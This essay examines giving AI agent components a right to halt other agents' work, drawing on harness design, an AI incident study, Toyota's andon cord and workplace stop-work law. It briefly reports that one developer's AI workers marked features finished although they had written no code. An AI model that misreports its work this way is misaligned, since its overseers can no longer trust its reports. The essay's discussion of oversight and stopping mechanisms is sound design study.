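# Halt rights for the components of AI agent systems: lessons from andon cords and stop-work authority

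## What a halt right is and where it would sit in a system of AI agents

A halt right is a standing power to stop work beyond one's own task. Some factories, most famously Toyota's, give it to every assembly worker, and many hazardous workplaces let any employee suspend a job they believe is dangerous. The person who calls a stop usually has no authority over the colleagues whose work is interrupted.

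Companies now run AI systems in which several language models divide a job among themselves. Should each model have a similar power to halt the others, and would that make the whole system easier for people to correct when something goes wrong? A language model only produces text, so what this power would amount to depends on how the system turns that text into action.

### From a model's text to an action

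An agent system consists of several AI model instances working on one task, the software that runs them, and the tools and credentials they use. Each model instance with a role, such as planner, worker or reviewer, is a component.

A language model on its own only writes text. To let it read a file or run a command, engineers write an ordinary program around it, called the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any actions specified in the reply and sends back the results. The loop repeats until the work is done.

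Suppose a worker has to delete an old log file. The harness sends it the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names the delete tool and the file. The harness checks this tool call against its rules, may ask a person for approval, and only then runs the tool, with whatever credentials (passwords and digital keys) the operator has supplied. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The legal scholar Oren Perez, who approaches the question from regulation, likewise writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and that sending the email depends on the program that holds the account.

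A model therefore cannot stop anything by itself either. If a worker writes "stop everything", that output has an effect only if the harness acts on it. So a halt right for a component is a rule in the harness to stop particular work when a particular kind of output arrives from that component.

The components also tend not to communicate directly with one another. In a common layout, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls hub-and-spoke, a central orchestrator splits the task, gives the pieces to specialised delegates and combines their results. The delegates generally cannot see the whole task. The design in *Kaer* (2026) prohibits direct messages between agents, and the orchestrator starts each subtask by passing along saved outputs from earlier ones. The person in charge may depend just as much on the orchestrator. In *Autonomous intelligence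 for mining productivity* (2026), a design for a mine's control room, the human dispatcher puts questions only to the orchestrator and gets one combined answer, with a trace of which agents contributed. In such a system, whatever a delegate detects reaches people and other components through the orchestrator's account of it.

### Binding and advisory halts

For an AI component, a halt right is the standing power to stop work beyond its own task. A worker that declines its own assignment is not using a halt right. Neither is a harness that cuts off a run at a preset limit, as Joshi's does after about 100 steps, because no component judged that the work should stop.

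A binding halt takes effect without anyone else's agreement and lasts until an authorised party lifts it. An advisory halt is a request to stop that another party may decline. Human workplaces use both, sometimes at the same site. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

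Inside a harness a binding halt would be a peculiar kind of tool call. Every other call is something that the harness or a person may refuse. The halt is the one request that the harness grants on sight, and it can afford to do so because the request only takes activity away. (Stopping can do damage of its own, of course, if the work stops halfway through something delicate.)

Halt rights are meant to improve correctability, which is how reliably people can stop, change or redirect a system once something is wrong. Correctability is a property of the whole system, and building the system from components that each do as they are told does not guarantee it. The following invented case shows why.

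### Twenty obedient components and one lost warning

A company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. It sets up twenty components: a planner, a reviewer and eighteen workers. Most of the workers copy batches of records and check that the counts match. When they have finished, one worker deletes the old copy.

While checking its batch, one of the copying workers opens the settings file for the whole migration and sees that the deletion step points at the live database, which customers are using. Deletion is not this worker's job. Its instructions are to finish the batch and include anything odd in its report to the planner, and it does so. The planner has received so many reports that the conversation is now longer than the model can take in at once, so the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The summary reads, "All batches copied and verified, some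 minor configuration notes." The planner then orders the deletion, and the deletion worker erases the customer records.

No component disobeyed anyone, and any of the twenty would have stopped at any moment if the engineer in charge had told it to. She had no reason to do so, because the one fact that would have given her a reason was lost two steps below her.

A worker's warning to a planner can be lost when the harness summarises a long conversation, which it does routinely. Joshi found that one harness summarises once the conversation fills half of the model's limit and another at 85%, and he notes that free-form summaries drop constraints. He proposes that every summary keep the standing rules, the person's own typed messages, and facts that the harness itself has measured, such as changed files and failing commands. A worker's warning, written in prose, falls under none of the three.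 The reviewer might not catch the omission either. *MadAgents* (2026) documents a design in which the orchestrator, planner and reviewer share one conversation and, once it gets too long, one summary, so a sentence missing for the planner can also be missing for the reviewer.

A subagent's warning can also reach the orchestrator intact without stopping the harmful action. This happens in one test case in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how attackers can mislead orchestrators.

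Testing the components one at a time would probably not have exposed the problem, since each would have passed. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) states more generally, and without qualification, that benchmarks for single agents do not predict how multi-agent systems perform. That claim deserves some caution because the paper describes itself as a single-model study, but the migration case doesn't depend on it.

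If the copying worker has a binding halt right, it still writes its report, but it can also send a halt to the harness without going through the planner. The harness then does not start the deletion. The records survive even if the summary is as bad as before, provided that the worker recognised what it saw and thought it serious enough to act on. An advisory halt sent to the planner would be much weaker, because the planner would still be working from the same thin summary.

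A halt right is for mistakes that got past whoever set up the permissions. Where somebody has foreseen the danger, restricting permissions is the better protection. For example, giving the deletion worker a credential that cannot open the live database works even if no component notices anything. Perez points out that the standard advice in computer security is preventive (the narrowest permissions the task requires, and human approval before consequential actions) and that none of it halts a system already running. Permissions can also be set wrongly. In the example, a person typed the wrong address into the settings, and the same person could easily have issued the wrong credential.

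### Stops from above and halts from below

Most discussion of stopping AI concerns stops ordered from above, by a person or a component acting for a person, and the worry is whether the system will comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports a typical test. The experimenters give an agent a tool for running commands on a remote machine and a harmless job with several steps. After the agent's first or second command, a halt arrives as text, either added to the command's output or inserted as a message in the conversation, and the experimenters check whether the agent issues any more commands. A stop delivered this way depends on the model's cooperation, whereas the harness can enforce a stop without it.

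When a component calls a halt from below, most of the difficulties come before the call. The component has to notice a hazard that may lie outside its assignment, judge that it matters, and then use its power to halt. The harness then has to honour the call, which takes ordinary, though not always easy, programming. The person in charge doesn't need to know anything beforehand. In the migration, the worker knew what the engineer didn't but lacked the engineer's authority to stop the work, which a right to halt from below would give it.

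A halt right can't replace the ability to stop the system from above. If all twenty components run on the same underlying model, they may well share a blind spot, and then none of them will call a halt. A binding halt takes power from the planner and the other workers, but not from the people in charge, as long as only they can lift it and they can still stop the system themselves.

### Four questions about any stop

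Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because it makes stopping a machine sound like a matter of building a good switch. He says any arrangement for stopping a machine has to settle four things: what can be stopped, how quickly and with what collateral harm (technical affordances); who may stop it (interruption authority); what evidence is enough to justify a stop (epistemic triggers); and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists (epistemic standing).

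His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. He has regulators, companies and bystanders in mind throughout, but the questions carry over to components without much strain:

| | Escalator button | The migration as described | The migration with a binding halt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped | The escalator, at once and usually safely | Any component, until the deletion runs | The same |
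| Who may stop it | Anyone present | The engineer and the planner | The engineer, the planner and any worker |
| On what evidence | A hazard in plain view | Whatever the summary contains | What a worker has seen for itself |
| Whose knowledge counts | Everyone's | The planner's | Each component's |

The first row is the same in both versions of the migration because the company already had the technical means to stop the deletion. A halt right changes the other three rows. The last change matters most because it lets a worker's observation count without the planner's endorsement.

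A halt right that is well designed on paper may still go unused. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later.

The first question is also harder for agentic AI. Perez identifies at least six places where someone could halt a running system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them and the power supply. Different firms usually control these, and a halt at one can leave activity running at another. A component's halt right would be a rule in the harness, so it would act mainly at the tool interfaces. It could keep the next deletion from starting, but it could do nothing about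 an email already sent.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems get stopped in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Its May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400 from the same summaries and reports. The models coded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. He excluded 187 incidents based on the first judgment, which left 1,213.

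In 972 of the cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. For example, a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol counts as "no stop", although the mall docked its robots within days. Institutions (companies, infrastructure providers, courts and agencies) made 209 of the 241 stops, and only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system.

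In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but something necessary was missing. In 506 of those, the technology existed and the missing piece was legal or institutional authority. But for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, the missing piece was technical in 30 of 35 cases. This is weak evidence about software agents, because only six of those 30 cases involved them, while 23 involved vehicles or robots.

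Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules fixed in advance, and coded any remaining cases against his own thesis. He then re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models can make the same mistake. The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on a coding rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The 80% finding is more robust. It is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and rises to about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way.

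The bigger reservation is that the catalogue collects things that went wrong. A stop that averted a harm is less likely to make the news, so 80% is not the rate at which AI hazards in general continue unstopped. None of Perez's categories singles out a halt that one model called on the work of others. His study gives a reason to care about who can stop what, but it doesn't test giving that power to components.

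### A halt file in working software

At least one builder has tried a halt right in a system of AI agents. In *The Factory Must Grow (Part III)*, Hayashi describes an orchestrator that hands programming jobs to AI workers. Over two weeks, the system marked about a dozen planned features as finished although the workers had produced no code. In another recurring fault, a script inside the worker loop timed out and killed the whole run, and the system marked the job as exhausted although nothing was wrong with the agent. Hayashi wanted the whole operation to stop while he investigated, so he borrowed a method from Toyota.

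Every worker writes a "verdict" file at the end of its run, and the orchestrator reads it to decide what to do next. A worker that detects a potential systemic risk can write "halt" as its verdict and exit. The orchestrator then locks the workflow and assigns no more work until a person clears the lock. In the terms used above, this is a binding halt that any worker may call, and a person holds restart authority.

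The lock would probably have saved the customer records if the copying worker had written its verdict before the deletion worker started. It keeps new work from starting, but Hayashi describes no way to stop a worker already on a job. A worker calls the halt by ending its own run, so it cannot call one and keep working.

Hayashi reports that agents used the halt several times in the first week, and that each time he traced the cause and improved the system. He doesn't report how many halts were false or how many hazards the agents let pass. This is one developer's account of his own software, but it shows that a halt right can be built and that models sometimes use it.

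When a worker reports success, Hayashi's orchestrator checks the workspace for actual changes and abandons the job if there are none, because, as he puts it, an AI worker can answer "yes" to anything. But when a worker reports danger, the lock closes at once and the report is checked afterwards. Hayashi defends this difference on the grounds that a false halt loses him five minutes and requires a restart, while a missed one can leave him with corrupted records and make the original fault hard to find in the logs. The five minutes is his own estimate and assumes that a person is on hand to clear the lock.

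## How the andon cord works on a Toyota assembly line

When a Toyota assembly worker pulls the cord, the line usually keeps moving while a team leader comes to help, and most of the time they solve the problem before the line stops. Hayashi's lock, which borrows from this practice, is stricter because it closes at once.

### From a loom to a cord

In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a power loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. A loom without such a device would go on weaving faulty cloth until somebody noticed. The automatic stop saved cloth, and it also saved labour because nobody had to stand and watch the loom. Toyota traces the principle it calls jidoka, loosely "automation with a human touch", to Toyoda's looms. Under jidoka, work stops when a machine or a person detects something abnormal.

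Workers who assemble cars by hand have to detect problems themselves, so they need a way to signal them. In Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, Mark Graban, a consultant and former General Motors (GM) engineer, traces the earliest Toyota example to an engine machining line at what is now the Honsha plant, probably in 1957. A worker who was falling behind pushed a button, which lit a yellow lamp. If the team couldn't recover before a set point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped. The system is named after the lamp, since *andon* is a Japanese word for a paper lantern.

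Ford had a similar cord before Toyota did. A 1931 book on its River Rouge complex describes workers stopping the conveyor with an overhead cord, which also lit a numbered lamp in a control room. Any worker could do this, and the company expected it. Toyota managers studied River Rouge in 1950 and may have taken the idea home, though Graban found no proof that they did. At Ford the conveyor stopped first, and a mechanic set out only if the stop lasted more than two minutes, whereas at Toyota help came before any stop.

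### One pull, step by step

Each worker on the line has a set of steps to complete on every car as it passes. At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, workers had about 55 seconds per car. Suppose a worker finds, 25 seconds into a job, that a seat-belt bolt won't go in straight.

She pulls the cord. A lamp with her station's number lights up on a large overhead board, and a tune plays. The team leader hears the tune and checks the board to see which station to go to. According to AllAboutLean, a manufacturing blog, the leader is within about fifty feet and takes about fifteen seconds to walk over, so he arrives at second 40.

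The line is still moving. It will stop only at the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends, which is another 15 seconds away. If the two of them get the bolt in by second 52 and the leader pulls the cord again, the signal clears and the line doesn't stop. The pull has then taken 27 seconds of the leader's time, and the other workers have carried on with their jobs.

If the thread is damaged and the repair takes a minute, the line stops at second 55 and restarts at about second 100. The 45-second stop is shorter than the time for one car. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which follows Liker and Meier's handbook *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, describes the line as a series of segments with small stocks of cars between them. Only the segment with the problem stops, while the next one works from its stock. Liker and Meier put these stocks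 at no more than about ten minutes of production in total, or roughly eleven cars at this pace.

Once the line is moving, the leader still has to find out why the bolt went in crooked. The tool may be worn, or the supplier may have sent a bad batch.

If she had noticed the bolt at second 45, the leader could not have reached her before the line stopped. If pulls came at random moments in a 55-second job, a leader who needs 15 seconds would arrive too late for about 27% of them. That is a good reason to want workers to pull the cord even when they only suspect a problem. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) reports that Toyota expects them to do so.

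### Why the line stops only at a fixed position

The delay gives the leader time to come and keeps the stop from interrupting other workers in the middle of their jobs. If the conveyor stopped immediately, a worker who had tightened three of five bolts would have to remember which two were left when the line restarted. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* identifies incorrect assembly as the danger of such interruptions. When the line stops at the fixed position, every worker has just finished one job and has not begun the next.

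A stop also delays production by more than the seconds it lasts. Liker and Meier compare a restart to traffic at a light that has just turned green, where the cars move off one after another and the whole queue takes a while to get going. The leader can avoid this delay by canceling the pull in time.

Some hazards require stopping the line before the end of a job. A commenter on Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons*, who seems to have inside knowledge of Toyota's plants, describes a separate "temp" stop that shuts the line down immediately, for instance when equipment has reached the end of its travel.

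An ordinary pull falls between a binding halt and an advisory one. The worker can pull the cord without anyone's agreement, and the line stops if nobody comes. But the leader can cancel the stop, sometimes before the defect is fixed. Graban's guide on a 2012 tour told him that Toyota leaders weigh stopping the line against repairing the defect later. A badly fitted steering wheel can wait for repair at the end of the line, but a faulty wiring harness deep inside the car can't.

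What happens when nobody acts is probably the most important detail. A former Ford employee, also commenting on Lean Blog, describes a system that Ford adopted in 2009 with two buttons, a white one to call the team leader and a red one to stop the line if the leader can't solve the problem. At Toyota, the line stops unless someone intervenes. With Ford's two buttons it runs unless someone intervenes a second time, and that person has to make a fresh decision to stop everybody. (Later sections return to two-stage halts for AI agents.)

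The cord itself matters less than the response it triggers. In 2014 Toyota began replacing overhead cords in some plants with yellow buttons at waist height, to clear the space above the line and make the line easier to rearrange. One reader objected that a worker can reach a cord from anywhere along the job but may have to walk to a button. Late that year Graban visited a Japanese plant that had buttons on the tool carts and cords in final assembly. Both set off lights and chimes and called a team leader. Toyota's current online factory tour mentions only the button.

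### How often workers pull it

Schifferes (2007), in the BBC report *The triumph of lean production*, wrote that workers at the Georgetown plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, cites the plant's own online tour, which gave a figure of 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles. Over a five-day week, that would be 25,000 pulls, more than twelve times the BBC's number.

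Neither source defines what it counts, and the counts may come from different years or cover different parts of the plant. One possible explanation is that the online tour counted every call for help, while the BBC reported only actual stops. Schifferes does describe a pull as "stopping the production line". This explanation is unconfirmed, but if it is right, about 8% of pulls ended in a stop, which would fit how the system works.

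The higher figure, 5,000 pulls, can hardly be a count of stops. A line that finishes a car every 55 seconds needs 110,000 seconds to build 2,000 of them, so 5,000 pulls works out to one about every 22 seconds of running time. If each pull had stopped even one segment for half a minute, the plant could not have come close to its output. Graban saw a similar pattern on a much smaller scale during a visit in 2012, with frequent calls for help and one line stop.

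A plant can tolerate frequent cord pulls because most of them cause little disruption. Workers at the Kentucky plant pulled the cord an average of two and a half times per vehicle, treating it as an ordinary tool of the job.

### Two pulls a week at Ford

Schifferes compared the Georgetown figure with that of a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where workers pulled the cord twice a week. Both figures are from about the same time, so they don't show that Ford workers had once pulled it more often. Schifferes doesn't give the number of workers or vehicles at Dearborn, so the rate per vehicle can't be calculated, but no plausible difference in size would explain a thousandfold gap in pulls.

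Dearborn's workers almost certainly saw problems and let them pass, since they pulled the cord only twice a week. He gives no defect figures for either plant, so this is an inference. But for fewer problems to explain the difference, Dearborn would have needed a thousandth of the faults of a plant that had spent years removing them. Dearborn was also new, and according to AllAboutLean, the line at a new Toyota plant probably stands still more than it runs in the first weeks, because people are still finding out what goes wrong.

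Schifferes blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* reports a conversation with Jeffrey Liker, the co-author of the handbook, who thought this accurate but incomplete. According to Liker, Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened and had created team leaders who were kept off production work so that they could answer pulls. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare Dearborn with a sister plant that built the same trucks without such leaders, and that the role would be eliminated if the leaders didn't prove their value.

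Dearborn started with enough people to respond, so a shortage of leaders alone doesn't explain the two pulls. The threat to the leaders may explain them, since workers had little reason to rely on a response that the company might soon withdraw. Liker also mentions the old seniority rules for choosing jobs. He believes the arrangement would have worked with more time, though he says he can't prove it. His account was published secondhand, and it leaves unclear whether the leaders were still in place when somebody counted the pulls. Mistrust and doubts about the response probably reinforced each other at Dearborn, and nothing in the record separates their effects.

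For newer evidence, Graban read about sixty anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford plants. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026), he quotes a Louisville assembler who wrote, "The line doesn't stop." He warns that such reviews can't establish how a plant operates. He also found similar complaints from BMW and Mercedes-Benz plants, so the reviews suggest the problem isn't limited to Ford or to American companies.

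### NUMMI and the rest of General Motors

The best-known attempt to bring the practice to another workforce began in 1984 in Fremont, California. A plant that GM had closed there two years earlier reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota ran the factory.

GM had taken the opposite approach to Toyota. It had a cardinal rule that the line must never stop, according to a passage from the radio programme This American Life reproduced on the link blog inks. The reasoning was that workers who could stop the line would do so all the time, because they didn't want to work. John Shook, whom Toyota hired in 1983 to help train the new workforce, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that the same worry came up in the planning of NUMMI. Some GM colleagues asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. They were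 told that Toyota meant to give the workers an obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem.

Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, studied the NUMMI plant through interviews with managers, workers and union officials, including its critics. Of the workers NUMMI hired, 85% had worked at the old plant. Absenteeism fell from about 25% before the closure to an average of 2.5% afterwards. (Shook's figures are 20% and 2%.) The old plant closed with more than 700 grievances outstanding, while workers at the new one filed about 30 in its first four years. Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States.

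Those results show that GM's fear was unfounded, at least at this plant. Workers with a very bad reputation received the power to stop the line and did not use it to avoid work. Everyone Adler spoke to agreed that they worked harder than before.

The figures don't isolate the cord's contribution, because NUMMI adopted Toyota's whole production system at once, along with a promise to treat layoffs as a last resort. The workers had also seen the plant close before, which may have made them more willing to accept a new system. Adler mainly credits standardised work, though he adds that a single case can't prove a theory. Teams at NUMMI wrote down each job movement by movement and followed that method until they agreed on a better one.

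Standardised work helps people know when to pull the cord, because someone who knows exactly how a job should go, and how long it should take, can tell at once when it has gone wrong. An AI worker with loosely worded instructions has a much vaguer standard for spotting problems.

Shook contrasts this with an assembly plant near Detroit, run by one of the three big American carmakers, that he visited in 1995. He watched a worker attach the wrong part and realise it just after the car had moved on. There was no cord and no team leader nearby. A red button about thirty paces away would have stopped the entire line and brought a supervisor, whose help the worker probably would not have welcomed. He did nothing, because pressing the button would have been far worse for him than letting the car go.

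GM had much less success spreading the NUMMI system. MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches* calls NUMMI's lessons "nearly impossible to transfer". Larry Spiegel, a NUMMI manager who went to help introduce the system at GM's Van Nuys plant, told This American Life that too many people there were convinced they didn't need to change. According to Lean Blog (2015), which quotes him, the Van Nuys workers had no trips to Japan, whereas every supervisor and team leader at NUMMI had trained in a Toyota plant for at least two weeks. Labor Notes (2010), a publication for union activists, seems to describe the same attempt, although it places the plant in Southgate. It reports that managers as well as workers resisted, and complains that This American Life ignored other unionised plants where workers had tried versions of Toyota's system and could judge it for themselves.

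Spiegel later succeeded at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, where Graban worked in the mid-1990s. Before Spiegel arrived as plant manager, a machining worker told Graban that he wanted to stop the line for quality checks but management told him to keep it running. Spiegel announced to 800 employees that the era of blaming workers was over. Graban recalls that the plant went from among the worst to the top quarter within a few years. This is one engineer's memory of his own workplace, but it suggests that the method could work inside GM.

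### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Leaders of Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle came back from a visit to Japan in 2002 wanting something similar, although hospitals have no conveyor and an operation has no fixed position where it can conveniently stop. Cathie Furman, the executive in charge of quality, admired how easily Toyota workers stopped an expensive line. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* quotes her on how different that was from health care, with its habits of blame and hierarchy.

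Some at the hospital feared, as Furman recalls in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, "that we would never get the line started again." The hospital's head, Gary Kaplan, went ahead anyway and asked his executives to drop what they were doing and answer the calls themselves. The hospital named these calls patient safety alerts, graded them by colour and, as Virginia Mason Institute describes, promised that nobody would suffer for reporting a problem. As at NUMMI, staff had a duty as well as a right to speak up, which *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* emphasises.

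Staff used the alerts, and the feared paralysis evidently did not happen. Slides from Virginia Mason Medical Center (2018) show the running total of alerts passing 1,000, then 10,000, and eventually reaching 85,000. If the alerts began no earlier than the 2002 trip, staff averaged at least 5,300 a year, or about 15 a day. The total doesn't distinguish alerts that stopped a procedure from those that only reported a problem.

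It is harder to tell whether the alerts made patients safer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Virginia Mason Medical Center took a page out of Toyota's book* reports 26 consecutive "A" grades for safety from the Leapfrog Group, a record that only 12 American hospitals share. But the grade covers the whole hospital, and Virginia Mason made many other changes in the same two decades.

In 2014, a hospital in Saskatoon, Canada, set up a telephone line for staff, patients and visitors, modelled on the systems at Toyota and Virginia Mason. The chief executive of the regional health authority wrote on Lean Blog that reports had more than doubled. Only the chair of the board could close the file on the most serious cases. Graban has also seen a hospital send its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a telephone that sometimes went to voicemail, so staff had the right to call a halt but couldn't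 be sure anyone would come.

### What made the practice work

Toyota's line keeps the production time lost to a cord pull low, but pulling the cord can still be hard for the worker. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* points out that a pull immediately lights up the worker's own station number, while a defect she lets pass will turn up later, somewhere else, with no one identified as responsible. Graban's guide in 2012 told him that speaking up about problems "doesn't come naturally" to Japanese workers either, because they value harmony so highly.

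A quick and friendly response makes pulling the cord easier on the worker, but the company has to employ enough team leaders beforehand to provide it. Graban counted roughly one team leader for every eight workers on his visit, and AllAboutLean gives one for every four or five. Takehiko Harada, a former Toyota manager, warned against giving leaders routine production work when no lamps are lit, since they then can't come when one lights up. Leaders do fill in for absent workers, according to AllAboutLean, and the next team's leader then watches over two teams. In many Western plants, one person is responsible for twenty or thirty operators on top of other duties, and the operators soon learn that pulling the cord is pointless. A worker at Hino, Toyota's truck-making subsidiary, described a similar problem in 2019, writing that leaders at his American plant were usually covering a station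 and not really free to help.

Trainees from NUMMI told Shook that they most wanted to take home from Japan the habit of asking "why" five times about a problem, where GM managers had in effect asked "who" five times. Shook adds that the Japanese trainers did call out people who kept repeating the same mistake, but they protected people who exposed problems, including their own.

This system wouldn't last if the same faults kept coming back, because leaders would spend their days answering pulls for them. Harada expected leaders to use quiet periods to find the causes of earlier calls. The repairs can be simple. Toyota workers have often been seen fixing a tool with duct tape and string and carrying on, according to AllAboutLean. It credits such repairs, made one stop after another, with bringing a new Toyota line that barely runs in its first weeks close to normal efficiency within a few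 months.

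## Stop-work authority in hazardous jobs and why it often goes unused

A pull of Toyota's cord usually takes up a few seconds of a team leader's time. Stopping a job on an oil rig or in a refinery can delay work for hours or days, the employer may deny that there was any danger, and whoever called the stop may need legal protection. Many laws loosely called stop-work authority give workers much less than the power to suspend a job, and the weakest only lets workers step back from their own tasks.

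### Refusing one's own task

At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried parts that sometimes fell. The company had hung a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch them, and maintenance workers climbed onto the screen to remove them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), several workers fell partly through the mesh, and one fell to the floor and survived. In 1973 the company began installing heavier mesh. On June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section it had not yet replaced.

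The company then forbade its workers to step on the screen or its frame. Two of them, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. On July 7 they took the matter to the maintenance superintendent, who disagreed but let them show their foreman the dangerous spots. On July 9 they asked the plant's safety director for a contact at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but he gave them the number, and Deemer called that day.

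The next night their foreman walked onto part of the frame and then ordered the two men onto the old mesh, apparently breaking the company's new rule. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

Their defence rested on a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, which gives workers no general right to walk off a job because it may be unsafe. It protects a refusal only if the worker acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would also have to see a real danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to call in the authorities. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the problem, without success. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* lists much the same conditions in plainer language, and FindLaw's *Exercise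 of any right afforded by the Act* shows that the test was still in place in January 2025.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in February 1980, more than five years after the shift in question, and left a lower court to decide whether the men should get their six hours' pay. A worker who refuses today takes a similar risk. He must decide on the spot, a court may examine the decision years later, and if it finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith, the employer may dismiss him.

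A refusal also leaves the hazard in place. The regulation gives workers no power to remove others from a dangerous place or to make the employer repair it, so the foreman could have looked for someone else to send up. A refusal stops only the refuser's own work, so nobody needs to lift it, and it isn't a halt right. In the database migration, a copying worker with this right could have stopped copying, but the deletion would still have gone ahead.

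Congress had considered two stronger bills, which would have let Labor Department officials shut down all or part of a plant in an emergency, for up to 72 hours under one and five days under the other. Business groups feared that officials would abuse this power. Representative Dominick Daniels, who sponsored one of the bills, said there was "no documentation for this fear" but dropped the power. The Labor Department therefore has to ask a court for an order to stop dangerous work against an employer's will.

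Some American workers can go a little further than Deemer and Cornwell did. According to OSHA, separate laws for railways and public transit also protect employees who refuse to authorise the use of hazardous equipment, track or structures. This refusal can keep other people from starting work, so it is closer to a halt right.

### Recommending a shutdown

California's refinery rule, adopted after the Chevron fire, separates the right to refuse work from the power to shut something down. CalChamber Alert's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017) reports that a working group convened by the governor's office had recommended changes.

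The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations also allows any employee, including a contractor's, to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. An employee's recommendation or an operator's order to stop work may cover all or part of an operation, and must be based on a process safety hazard, such as a weakness that could release flammable or toxic material.

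The binding order may be reserved for the operator because shutting down a refinery unit is delicate work. A contractor who smells gas may be right that something is wrong but not know which valves to close first. The operator does know, and he works at the unit, so the decision is made there rather than at head office.

The stop-work provisions include no deadline for the operator's answer, no penalty for a mistaken recommendation, and no specific protection for the person who made it. They do require the employer to document every recommendation and every shutdown. An investigator could check after an accident whether somebody had recommended stopping, which makes a recommendation harder to ignore. Employees may also report hazards anonymously, and the employer then has thirty days to reply in writing, which is reasonable for a corroding pipe but too slow for a leak. The California Legislature's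 analysis of a later bill, SB 966, lists the same three powers, with an April 2027 deadline for employers to put them in place.

### Stopping the whole job offshore

The American rule for offshore oil and gas, 30 CFR 250.1930, comes closest to the binding halt described for AI components. The federal offshore regulator added it in 2013, three years after the Macondo blowout. It gives everyone on a facility "the responsibility and authority" to stop work that creates an imminent risk to people or the environment, so a worker can stop a job that threatens only the sea.

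Suppose a crane operator's assistant sees that a load is about to swing over a live gas line. She calls a stop, and whoever receives the call must comply at once. The person in charge of the lift must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, which here probably means setting the load down first. Toyota's fixed position serves the same purpose. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" over the facility determines that the imminent danger doesn't exist or has passed. That person must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

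The operating company must name in advance who holds that authority. If several facilities work together, one person must hold it for the whole operation, so that two managers can't give contradictory orders about a restart.

The stop-work section is weak on restarts, because the holder of ultimate work authority may lift a stop a minute after it begins, without consulting the person who called it or getting a review from outside the company. The section forbids reprisals and has no bad-faith clause, so a caller who was wrong faces less explicit risk than a worker who relies on the refusal regulation. But the protection is a sentence that the company must write into its own procedures, and the caller may still have to work for the people she interrupted.

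### Representatives who can stop other people's work

In Sweden the power to stop a job belongs mainly to safety representatives, whom the workers' side appoints from among the staff. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a representative may suspend work that poses a serious and immediate threat to the life or health of an employee or hired worker.

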